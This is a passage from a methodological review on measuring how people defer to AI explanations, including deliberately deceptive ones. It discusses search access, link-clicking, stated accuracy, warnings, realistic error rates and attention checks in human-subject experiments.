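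The experiment is too small to settle whether search results protect people from a wrong explanation. Adding them raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but each figure comes from only about 70 answers. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval from roughly a 5-point loss to a 21-point gain. In their introduction, Si and colleagues write that combining search results with explanations significantly reduced overreliance, but their test of this difference was not significant (p = 0.15).

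The contrastive explanations significantly reduced overreliance, but they also lowered accuracy when the single explanation was right. Participants often had no way to choose between the two arguments. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated "third" when arguing for the claim and wrote "fifth", the correct answer, when arguing against it. A reader who didn't know Torre's rank could only guess which text to believe.

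When people without search results rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave (41%) was that it contradicted itself. People with search results mostly relied on the retrieved paragraphs (64%). Current models presumably contradict themselves less often than GPT-3.5 did, so readers without a source may now find errors harder to spot.

### Links and contradictions

Si and colleagues showed the evidence on the screen, whereas commercial chatbots more often provide links that people have to open. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links help. They asked 308 US adults on Prolific eight questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them replies from a fictional AI called Theta. Each question was difficult enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly.

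Theta gave four right and four wrong answers. Each kind of answer appeared once on its own, once with an explanation, once with three links and once with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to do their own searches. The table shows the deference rates.

| Theta's reply | Deference when wrong | Deference when right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% |
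| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Without an explanation, links lowered deference to wrong answers by 10 points and raised deference to right ones by 6, so people seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations raised deference to both. People deferred to wrong answers with both an explanation and links almost as much as to wrong answers with neither. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show the net shifts relative to having no AI.

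Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and participants opened at least one link for only 26% of the replies that had them. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they had links but opened none. Even those who opened a link usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, although Kim and colleagues had checked that the links were real and relevant.

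Links may also affect people who don't open them. On questions that Theta got wrong, accuracy was 19.5% without links and about 27.5% with them. Nearly half of that improvement came from replies whose links nobody opened. Participants may have thought more carefully when they saw that sources existed, or learned something from the web addresses, but the experiment wasn't designed to test either explanation.

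In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. The participants opened sources in 64% of cases, more than twice the rate in the online experiment. The settings differed in several ways, but being watched may well have made people more careful.

People can detect some errors without looking anything up. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People deferred to self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and to consistent wrong ones 83.3% of the time. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

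In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about replacing search with AI. Citing Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), they warn that people may base decisions on a language model's answer even when it is false.

### When searching makes false news more believable

Si and Kim and their colleagues chose sources that were mostly accurate. People who search the open web may find much worse ones. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked people to judge popular news articles, most of them two or three days old. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In each of five experiments, the researchers encouraged or required some people to search online before judging, then compared their ratings with those of people who were not prompted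 to search or with their own earlier ratings. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often people rated an article as true.

| Articles and comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| New articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| The same articles 3–6 months later, same people before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
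| New COVID-19 articles, same people before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| New articles, separate groups, with browser tracking | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The increases for false articles were all statistically significant, but the 2.1- and 3.0-point increases for true articles were not. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated an article as true changed their answer to "false".

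Searching can still be useful. In both experiments with separate groups, it increased belief in true articles more than it increased belief in false ones. But it often doesn't correct a false belief.

Browser tracking in the last experiment suggests that unreliable search results may explain this. Of the people who searched about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site among the top ten Google results, compared with 15% of those who searched about true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least 10% of their links from unreliable news sites, which could mean one link out of ten. Among people who saw only very reliable sites, it didn't change compared with the group that didn't have to search. The researchers couldn't randomize the quality of search results, so people who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

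Search tends to return poor evidence when few reputable outlets have covered a story, a situation researchers call a "data void". Fact-checkers may take days or weeks to respond to false articles and never get to most of them. Unreliable sites copy from one another, so a false story can appear to have several independent sources.

Search terms matter too. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a misleading article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches containing that phrase returned unreliable sites, while searches containing "famine" without "engineered" returned none. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline or address.

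A deceptive explanation could have the same effect by giving people distinctive but misleading phrases to search for. Aslett and colleagues didn't study AI explanations, and their tracking data date from about 2021, before AI summaries appeared above many search results. Their participants also searched because a researcher had told them to, and people who search because they are already suspicious might choose better terms.

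A smaller study found the opposite. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching online, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic alone can't explain the different result, since one of the experiments by Aslett and colleagues was also about COVID-19. The evidence people find by searching can apparently move their beliefs in either direction.

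### How often people open sources in ordinary use

The best data on ordinary behavior come from search engines. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

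The summaries didn't necessarily cause the difference between 8% and 15%. Google shows them more often for long searches and questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same percentages, apparently from the same data, and adds an analysis that accounts for the type of search and each user's habits. The paper still cautions that it can't establish whether the summaries caused the difference.

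More recent figures are similar. The research firm SparkToro found that from January to April 2026, AI summaries appeared on more than 20% of Google searches, and click-through rates were nearly 60% lower on those searches (reported in Search Engine Land, 2026).

Chatbot users seem to open sources somewhat more often, though the evidence is thinner. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, the highest rates for any AI system tested. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, describes a UK survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. That is a share of users, and the rate per answer could be much lower. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 39%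 of participants opened a link at least once, although they did so for only 26% of replies.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Someone may click just to read more, or may check a claim later by asking a friend. Most searches also concern things that nobody would bother to verify, such as a shop's opening hours. People presumably check more often when more is at stake, but not always. Lawyers have filed court documents with citations invented by a chatbot, which they could have looked up.

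### The effect of a search and the effect of access

How much search protects people depends on both how much a search helps and how many people do one. In an invented example, 60% of people accept a false claim when an AI argues for it. Looking it up would cut deference by 20 points, to 40%, but only 10% of people do so. The average is then

0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 40% = 58%

Search access lowered average deference by only 2 points. Measured deference would be 60% in an experiment where nobody could search, close to the true figure of 58%, but 40% in one where everyone had to search, which would seriously underestimate how often the AI misleads people.

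For a question about a medicine, perhaps 70% of people would look for a second source, which would make average deference 46%. An experiment that forbade search would then overestimate deference by 14 percentage points, while one that required it would underestimate deference by 6. The lack of search is therefore a small problem if an experiment represents casual reading but a large one if it represents careful research.

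The calculation assumes that searching helps. If it instead makes people 7 points more likely to accept the claim, as it did for false articles in some experiments by Aslett and colleagues, average deference would rise by 0.7 points when 10% search and by 4.9 points when 70% do.

Comparing people who searched with people who didn't can also exaggerate the effect of searching, because those who search are often the ones who already had doubts. Suppose the 10% who search would have accepted the claim 45% of the time without searching, and searching lowers this to 40%. If the average without search is 60%, the others must accept the claim about 62% of the time. The two groups would then differ by almost 22 points, although searching lowered the searchers' acceptance by only 5 points. The same problem affects the comparison between participants who opened Theta's links and those who didn't.

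### Better designs

For most questions about ordinary use, researchers should allow searching without requiring it. A neutral sentence such as "You may use other sources if you normally would" is enough. They can then forbid a random group of participants to search, which avoids comparing doubters with everyone else. In the first invented example, average deference is 2 points lower in the group with access, and 10% of that group search. Dividing 2 by 0.10 gives the 20-point effect of a search. This calculation works only if access doesn't affect people who don't use it, and the experiment with Theta's links raises some doubt about that.

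The drawback is that detecting a 2-point difference four times out of five would take about 9,400 people per group if each judged one claim. A cheaper approach is to run two studies. In one, researchers randomly encourage some people to search, as Aslett and colleagues did, and measure how much it changes their answers. In the other, they record how many people search without encouragement. Combining the two gives a rough estimate for ordinary use, though people who search only when prompted may benefit more or less than people who search by choice.

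Researchers also need a record of who searched. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants a web search button and used a browser extension to log which tab they were viewing. The extension ran only during the questions, and participants could see the recorded addresses and delete any they didn't want to share. This kind of extension misses searches on a phone, and some people will refuse to install it or will check more carefully because they know it is there. Asking participants at the end whether they used other sources can catch some of the missed searches.

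Simpler methods are less accurate. *Looking up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions in Web Surveys* (2020) used a script that detects when people leave the survey page, and estimated that about 30% looked up answers. But Munzert and colleagues found that 66% of their German participants visited other sites during a survey, and only about a third of those were looking for answers. Many of the others were checking email, shopping or watching videos. A statistical model that used response times detected only 60% of the lookups, and 40% of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

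If every false claim in a study has a prominent fact-check, searching will look more protective than it is for breaking news. A good set of claims would include some with plenty of reliable coverage and some with little. Researchers should save the search results that participants saw, including any AI summary, because search pages change often.

Researchers should report average deference among everyone who had access to search, average deference among those who searched, and the share who searched. They should report these figures separately for deceptive and honest explanations.

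Forbidding search still makes sense when the aim is to measure how persuasive a text is by itself. Researchers can firmly tell participants not to search, ask them to promise they won't, remind them, and add a catch question to estimate how many searched anyway.

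## Checking what participants knew about the AI's reliability

Someone who expects an AI to be right almost every time has little reason to look anything up. In an experiment, that expectation can come from stated reliability, what the researchers tell participants about how often the AI is right. It can also come from the session error rate, the share of the AI's answers in the experiment that are wrong. Participants also bring beliefs from using chatbots and hearing about them.

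Telling participants how reliable an AI is can change how much they defer to it before it has answered anything. The AI's error rate during the session can change their deference only if they notice the errors or somebody points them out. Participants' experience with AI outside the experiment probably matters most when researchers say nothing about reliability, as may have happened in the MIT experiment. That experience varies a lot. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants knew that language models sometimes "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact. When asked whether they had encountered a hallucination, 68% said they had, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure. If the MIT researchers collected their data in 2022, few of their participants would have had much experience with chatbots like ChatGPT, so the same experiment might produce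 a different level of deference today.

### Stating how accurate a system is

The standard experiment on stated reliability predates modern chatbots. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach had 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, a worker made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction and could then switch. The researchers told some workers that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and told others nothing. Everyone saw the same predictions, but all the stated accuracies were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that agreed on all 40 dates.

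At first, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it. Workers told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched more often than the rest, while those told 60% or 70% switched about as often as those told nothing. Halfway through, workers saw their own score and the model's score, and the model's was 80% for everyone. After that, stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation.

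In a second experiment, with 757 people, Yin and colleagues varied the model's record. Once people learned that the model had been right on 55% of the first 20 dates, whether the researchers had claimed 60% or 90% accuracy made no significant difference, but the claim still mattered after a perfect record. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time in the first half, and everyone saw identical predictions in the second half. People switched more often after a better record, whatever the stated accuracy.

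A statement about accuracy can therefore still affect people after they have used the system, but less strongly. However, the model's predictions came without reasons. The measure of switching also did not separate right predictions from wrong ones, so a modest accuracy claim may have led people to reject good predictions as well as bad ones.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of how people detect deceptive text with a machine's help, found that even a claim of 50% accuracy made people trust the machine more than no claim did. Expressing the accuracy as a frequency instead of a percentage almost removed this effect. People may find a percentage reassuring simply because it suggests that someone measured the accuracy.

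### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants had strong enough math skills for an interview. Some worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI and were correctly told in their instructions that it was right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. The recruiters practiced on four applications alone and, if they had an AI, on eight more with its help, learning after each one whether they had been right. They then judged 32 applications without feedback. The table covers those 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. It combines the published average for recruiters working alone with the estimated effect of each AI.

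| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They also seem to have kept spending extra time after the feedback stopped. Compared with recruiters working alone, they spent 12.5 more seconds per application in the first half of the main task and 7.8 more in the second. Because the AI's stated and actual accuracy varied together, the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of practice.

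People often retell this study as evidence that good AI makes workers careless and worse at their jobs. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a version from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none. Dell'Acqua's tables don't support the comparison with no AI, because recruiters with the 85% AI were slightly more accurate than those working alone. The one-point difference in accuracy between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The 75% group had a clearer advantage on a ten-point score that also counted confidence, 7.37 to 7.16 (p = 0.06).

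Dell'Acqua doesn't report separately how often recruiters followed right and wrong recommendations, but these rates can be inferred from the averages. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have followed about 78% of its right recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones. With the 75% AI, the figures would be 69% and 5%. The 5% is hard to believe because recruiters working alone got 28% of all decisions wrong, so a group that followed so few of the AI's mistakes would have been unusually accurate on the very applications that misled the AI. The published rate for following the 75% AI may therefore not be a simple rate of agreement, and it is unclear how well the lower stated accuracy protected recruiters from errors.

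### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

Commercial chatbots usually carry a general notice that they can make mistakes, but rarely an accuracy figure. The notice is the same for every answer, so it gives no information about which answers are wrong. It can improve people's judgment only by making them look more closely. Otherwise, it can only lower deference to right and wrong answers alike. General distrust has a drawback. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who trusted chatbots less were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

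*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the wording that ChatGPT users see. In the study, 186 medical students were each given three cases with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, they saw an explanation for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Half the students also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

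The published interval is wide enough that the warning could have lowered the rate of changed diagnoses to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. The students were also skeptical to begin with, so the warning had little deference to reduce, and ordinary users might react more strongly. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made every case ambiguous, so neither diagnosis was wrong and the result can't show whether the warning improved anyone's judgment. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059). The warning may have made them more skeptical without changing what they decided. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, sensibly classifies such studies by whether they measure skepticism, checking or reliance, since a cue can affect one of these and not the others.

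*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025) had a more encouraging result. In this online experiment with 208 Korean adults, those warned about AI hallucination accepted less AI-generated misinformation (p = 0.001). This is evidence of better judgment only if the warning didn't also make people accept fewer true statements. The warning may have worked better than a general notice because it was specifically about false statements, but the two studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

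In an experiment described by TRR 318, a research center in Germany, some participants were told to question every piece of AI advice. This instruction had "hardly any impact" on how they used the advice, but they did notice and react when the AI began to make more errors.

### Answers that express doubt

Unlike a general notice, expressed uncertainty can vary from one answer to the next. A chatbot that hedges mainly when it is wrong gives users a reason to reject those answers and keep the rest. But if it hedges at random, users may lose as much from doubting right answers as they gain from doubting wrong ones.

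*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. Marking it on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more. A single rating for the whole answer and ratings of how its claims were related did not increase agreement, but both made people less confident in their own answers. More agreement helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the overall change in agreement doesn't show whether the display was useful. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people trusted a model more when it expressed medium uncertainty, which suggests that some doubt can make an AI seem more honest.

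*U-Lens* (2026) lists studies in which verbal uncertainty affected trust, confidence, agreement, reliance and task performance. Most deceptive explanations in laboratory experiments express no uncertainty. The MIT team's GPT-3 texts opened with an unqualified verdict, and Claude often sounded completely certain in the quiz. This confidence is realistic for propaganda, but the experiments may overstate how confident an ordinary chatbot usually sounds when it is wrong.

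### Half wrong in the laboratory

About half of the AI's answers were wrong in the MIT experiment, the quiz with Claude and Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) also used an even split with newer models. Some of its participants judged eight genuine answers, eight hallucinated ones and two refusals, all prepared with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An even split gives the most precise comparison between right and wrong answers for a given number of participants.

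Chatbots' real errors are usually rarer and unevenly distributed. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven AI systems in which 14% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Gardner (2026), writing for the nonprofit that commissioned the test, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 5.9% of the logistics answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all election questions, only 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

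The error rate also varied by chatbot. On voting questions, a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

Other tests that autumn produced higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers is a stricter test than counting only factual errors, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, in which error rates for some basic information reached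 48%. A session in which half of the answers are wrong might therefore resemble using a poor chatbot on a topic it handles badly, but not ordinary use in general.

Nearly everything a propagandist's bot posts about its chosen subject may be false, so an experiment in which the AI is wrong 50% of the time could overstate such a bot's reliability.

### What people learn from errors

Frequent errors can make participants more suspicious of an AI than ordinary users are. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an advisor, which was in fact OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The instructions warned that the advisor "may not always be correct". Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer on all,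 half or none of the first four questions. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

Jones and colleagues tracked how often the advisor persuaded students when it disagreed with them. Between the first and fourth questions, its success rate rose from 80% to 95% if it was always right, fell from 77% to 54% if it was right half the time, and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. The groups were small, but the pattern is clear. The fifth question was one the student had been unsure about, and the advisor always argued against the student's answer. The always-wrong advisor still succeeded 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

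The students seem to have distrusted the advisor even when it was right. On the fifth question, the advisor, which had always been wrong until then, argued for the right answer with some students and a wrong answer with others. It seems to have swayed the students less when it was right. The analysis included only 36 people, so this result may not hold up, but it is what one would expect if the students had learned to distrust the advisor but hadn't learned to evaluate its arguments.

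Without feedback, the students learned little about which advisors to trust. In a second experiment, 128 students were not shown the correct answers between questions, and an advisor's record made no reliable difference to how persuasive it was. In Jones and colleagues' overall figures, which include later experiments, people who got feedback followed a consistently right advisor 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

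The MIT researchers report no feedback before the debriefing, so the high error rate probably raised less suspicion than it would have if the experiment had revealed the answers. Some participants must have recognized errors on their own, since a few of the texts were nonsense. In the quiz, participants deferred less to Claude's false arguments as the ten questions went on, but their deference to its honest ones barely changed. This also suggests that people can catch some errors as they go.

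When errors are rare, people have fewer chances to learn that an AI is unreliable. Suppose a person recognizes one wrong answer in four and reads 20 answers. With an error rate of 50%, the chance of noticing at least one error is 93%. With an error rate of 14% it is 51%, and with 5% it is 22%. At the 5% rate, most people would finish the session believing that the AI had been right every time.

Rare errors may also be harder to spot. The best-known evidence comes from a 2005 visual search experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, partly because they stopped looking sooner. Judging a claim is a different task, since a false statement has no particular appearance to search for. But the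 recruiters with the 85% AI also spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, so people seem to look less carefully when they expect fewer mistakes.

A realistic error rate would therefore probably make people more likely to accept any given wrong answer, but reduce the total number of wrong answers they accept. As a hypothetical example, if people accepted 40% of wrong answers in a laboratory where half of the answers were wrong, and 70% in ordinary use where only 5% were, they would accept 20 wrong answers out of every 100 answers in the laboratory and 3.5 in ordinary use. Applying the laboratory results to ordinary use would then underestimate how likely people are to accept a given wrong answer, but greatly overestimate the total harm.

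But one memorable error can outweigh a long record of good performance. Yin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human judgment. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that reliance depends more on how salient recent errors are than on a stable attitude of trust. A user who was recently embarrassed by a chatbot's mistake may therefore be more careful than the chatbot's average error rate would predict.

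### When accepting an unchecked answer is reasonable

Deferring to a usually accurate system without checking can be good judgment. Take a question with two possible answers. A person's own answer is right with probability h, the AI's is right with probability r, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

r(1 − h) ÷ [r(1 − h) + (1 − r)h]

If h is 70%, roughly the accuracy of people who took the quiz alone, and r is 86%, the AI is right in 72% of disagreements, so it makes sense to follow it unless there is a specific reason for doubt. If r is 50%, as in many experiments, the AI is right in only 30% of disagreements and the person should ignore it. The AI is more likely than the person to be right in a disagreement exactly when r exceeds h, so someone who is 90% sure of an answer should normally keep it even when an 86% accurate AI disagrees.

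People appear to follow something like this rule. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that people trusted the model more after learning it had outscored them, unless its score was well below its stated accuracy.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) turns the same idea into a benchmark, which is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always keeping the human answer. Recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate could have scored about 85% by accepting every recommendation, but they averaged 74%. Their main problem was that they deferred too little, although a researcher who looked only at the AI's mistakes would have concluded that they deferred too much.

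The quiz with Claude shows how much the session error rate affects this kind of verdict. Accuracy was 82.4% after honest arguments and 55.1% after deceptive ones, so with an even split of the two, people averaged about 69%, slightly worse than the 70.2% of those working alone. If Claude had been wrong only 14% of the time and people had reacted the same way to each kind of argument, they would have averaged 78.6%, about eight points better than those working alone.

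A participant who accepts a deceptive explanation may have reasoned sensibly from experience with more accurate systems and had no way of knowing that this one was wrong half the time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the general point that appropriate reliance depends on the task and the accuracy of the advice.

This argument for deferring to the AI has limits. The formula assumes that people and AI make unrelated mistakes, but both may fail on the same hard questions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers attribute this to their deliberate choice of difficult questions and don't expect it to generalize. A user who knows only an AI's overall accuracy can also misjudge its accuracy on a particular topic, as the 5.1% and 13.9% error rates on election questions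 illustrate, although those two figures used different definitions of error. And deferring may be sensible for trivia but not for a registration deadline, where a mistake could keep someone from voting and the official website is easy to check.

### Better designs

Researchers who want to generalize to ordinary use should set the AI's error rate in the session to match a situation they name, and report that rate. Participants will then see fewer wrong answers. Someone who judges 20 claims sees ten wrong answers when half are wrong, fewer than three at a 14% error rate and one at 5%. Collecting as many judgments of wrong answers as at 50% would take about 3.6 times as many people at 14%, and ten times as many at 5%.

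A cheaper option is to adapt the third experiment by Yin and colleagues. Researchers could randomly assign participants to two groups, with 5% of the AI's answers wrong in the first half for one group and 50% wrong for the other, then show both groups the same deceptive and honest explanations. The difference between the groups would show how much the usual even split distorts the results. The main version should give participants no feedback, or only delayed and occasional feedback as in real life, because the students in the study by Jones and colleagues learned from immediate corrections that few chatbot users receive.

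An experiment's warnings about the AI's reliability should match the real product's in wording, size and position. The university chatbot in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) displayed its warning about hallucinations only on the login page, so a user could easily forget it before asking a question. An experiment that put a prominent warning beside every explanation would test something different. Researchers can randomize whether participants see the realistic warning, and should report its effects on acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

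The most informative addition is to ask participants directly how reliable they think the AI is. Before the task, researchers can ask, "Out of 100 answers from this AI to questions like these, how many do you expect to be right?" At the end, they can repeat the question and also ask how many answers participants think they would get right alone. Jones and colleagues asked afterward how often the advisor had been wrong, and ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 3.0 for the always-right advisor to 5.6 for the always-wrong one, so people can answer such questions meaningfully. Because asking beforehand might prompt suspicion, a random half of participants should get the question only at the end.

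Asking participants how often they expect the AI to be right lets a researcher distinguish between two people who accepted the same false claim. One deferred to the AI because they expected it to be right 95 times in 100. That estimate was mistaken, and accurate information about the system could correct it. The other accepted the claim despite expecting the AI to be right only half the time, perhaps because the explanation was persuasive or because resisting it didn't seem worth the effort.

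## Checking who paid attention and who was excluded

A participant can accept a false claim without having read the explanation. Some paid participants hurry through studies to earn more per hour. Researchers try to catch them with attention checks and often exclude those who fail. Both inattention and exclusions can change how persuasive deceptive explanations appear.

### What attention checks detect

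The most common check is a questionnaire item that tells participants which answer to choose, such as "Please select 'Disagree'". Passing it shows only that the participant read that line. The checks in *Data quality in online human-subjects research* included leaving a text box empty, multiplying 3 by 4 and reporting any color blindness from a list that contained "red-blue", a type that doesn't exist.

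Recall questions, which ask participants what a text said, come closer to measuring what matters in these experiments. But they also test memory, and participants can only be asked about the AI's explanation after they have seen it. A practice passage avoids this timing problem because participants read a short, unrelated text and answer a question about it before the experiment begins.

Response times can identify people who answer too quickly to have read anything. Long response times are harder to interpret, because the participant may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

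Different checks tend to catch different people. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021), 126 of 564 participants failed at least one of three checks, on logic, honesty and time, but only six failed all three. A check can also be faulty. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-written explanations, 41 people, about a third of the sample, failed one trivial question. The researchers suspected that the question was at fault, because 27 of the 41 passed both of the other checks.

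Passing a standard attention check is weak evidence that a participant read the AI's explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked Prolific participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first on their own and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion. Only 8.7% failed the standard check, a question that told them which answer to give. But the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one of the AI's explanations, and 87% of those who had passed the standard check failed to follow it.

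The 87% figure probably overstates the problem. The hidden test was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read further. Some may also have seen the odd instruction and ignored it. Even so, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. The MIT study had only one check, at the start, and nearly everyone passed it, so we can't tell how many of its participants read the explanations.

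### Which way inattention biases the result

The effect of inattention depends on what people do when they aren't reading. Suppose deceptive explanations move readers' ratings by 1.0 point on average, but a fifth of participants ignore the text and leave a preset slider alone. The measured shift is then

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 points

The MIT study used a preset slider, so hurried participants would have diluted its results in this way.

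If inattentive people instead copy the AI's verdict, they inflate the measured shift. Someone who first rated a false headline 2 and then moves the slider to 5 because the AI called it true adds a shift of 3 points. If a fifth of participants do this and the rest shift by an average of 1 point, the measured shift is 1.4 points.

How inattentive participants answer depends largely on the response format. If a slider is preset, the easiest response is to leave it where it is. If participants must answer a blank question below a verdict in capital letters, they can easily copy the verdict, and an "accept" button makes copying even easier. If the answer options are far from the AI's text, hurried participants may click at random.

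The next table applies this to an invented quiz with two answers per question. Among attentive participants, deceptive arguments raise the share choosing the wrong answer from 30% to 45%, and honest ones raise the share choosing the right answer from 70% to 82%. A fifth of participants are inattentive, and those of them who would copy an AI's verdict click at random when there is no AI.

| What inattentive people do | Deference to false arguments | Deceptive net shift | Honest net shift | Gap |
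| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is inattentive | 45% | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Answer as they would without an AI | 42% | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Click at random | 46% | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Copy the AI's verdict | 56% | 22 | 19.6 | 2.4 |

Participants who click at random barely change the deference rate but cut the net shift by a fifth. Participants who copy the AI's verdict raise both measures. The gap between the deceptive and honest conditions shrinks by the same amount in all three cases, because copiers follow honest and deceptive verdicts equally. When participants give ratings on a slider, copying can widen the gap instead, because ratings of false headlines usually have more room to rise than to fall.

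### Evidence from survey experiments

Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2021), in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, repeated 12 published survey experiments in 2020 with participants from Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents. Effects that had the same direction as in the original studies were on average 73% as large. About 70% of Lucid participants passed attention checks at the time. If the other 30% didn't respond to the treatments at all, the average effect among those who passed would be 73% divided by 0.70, or 104% of the original size.

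Peyton and colleagues offer inattention as only a partial explanation for the smaller effects, since the earlier samples must have included inattentive people too. Effects in an experiment on attitudes toward immigrants kept 87% of their original size, while the others averaged 48%, according to *Errata for Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022)*. Inattention alone should have shrunk them by similar proportions, unless some treatments needed much closer reading than others.

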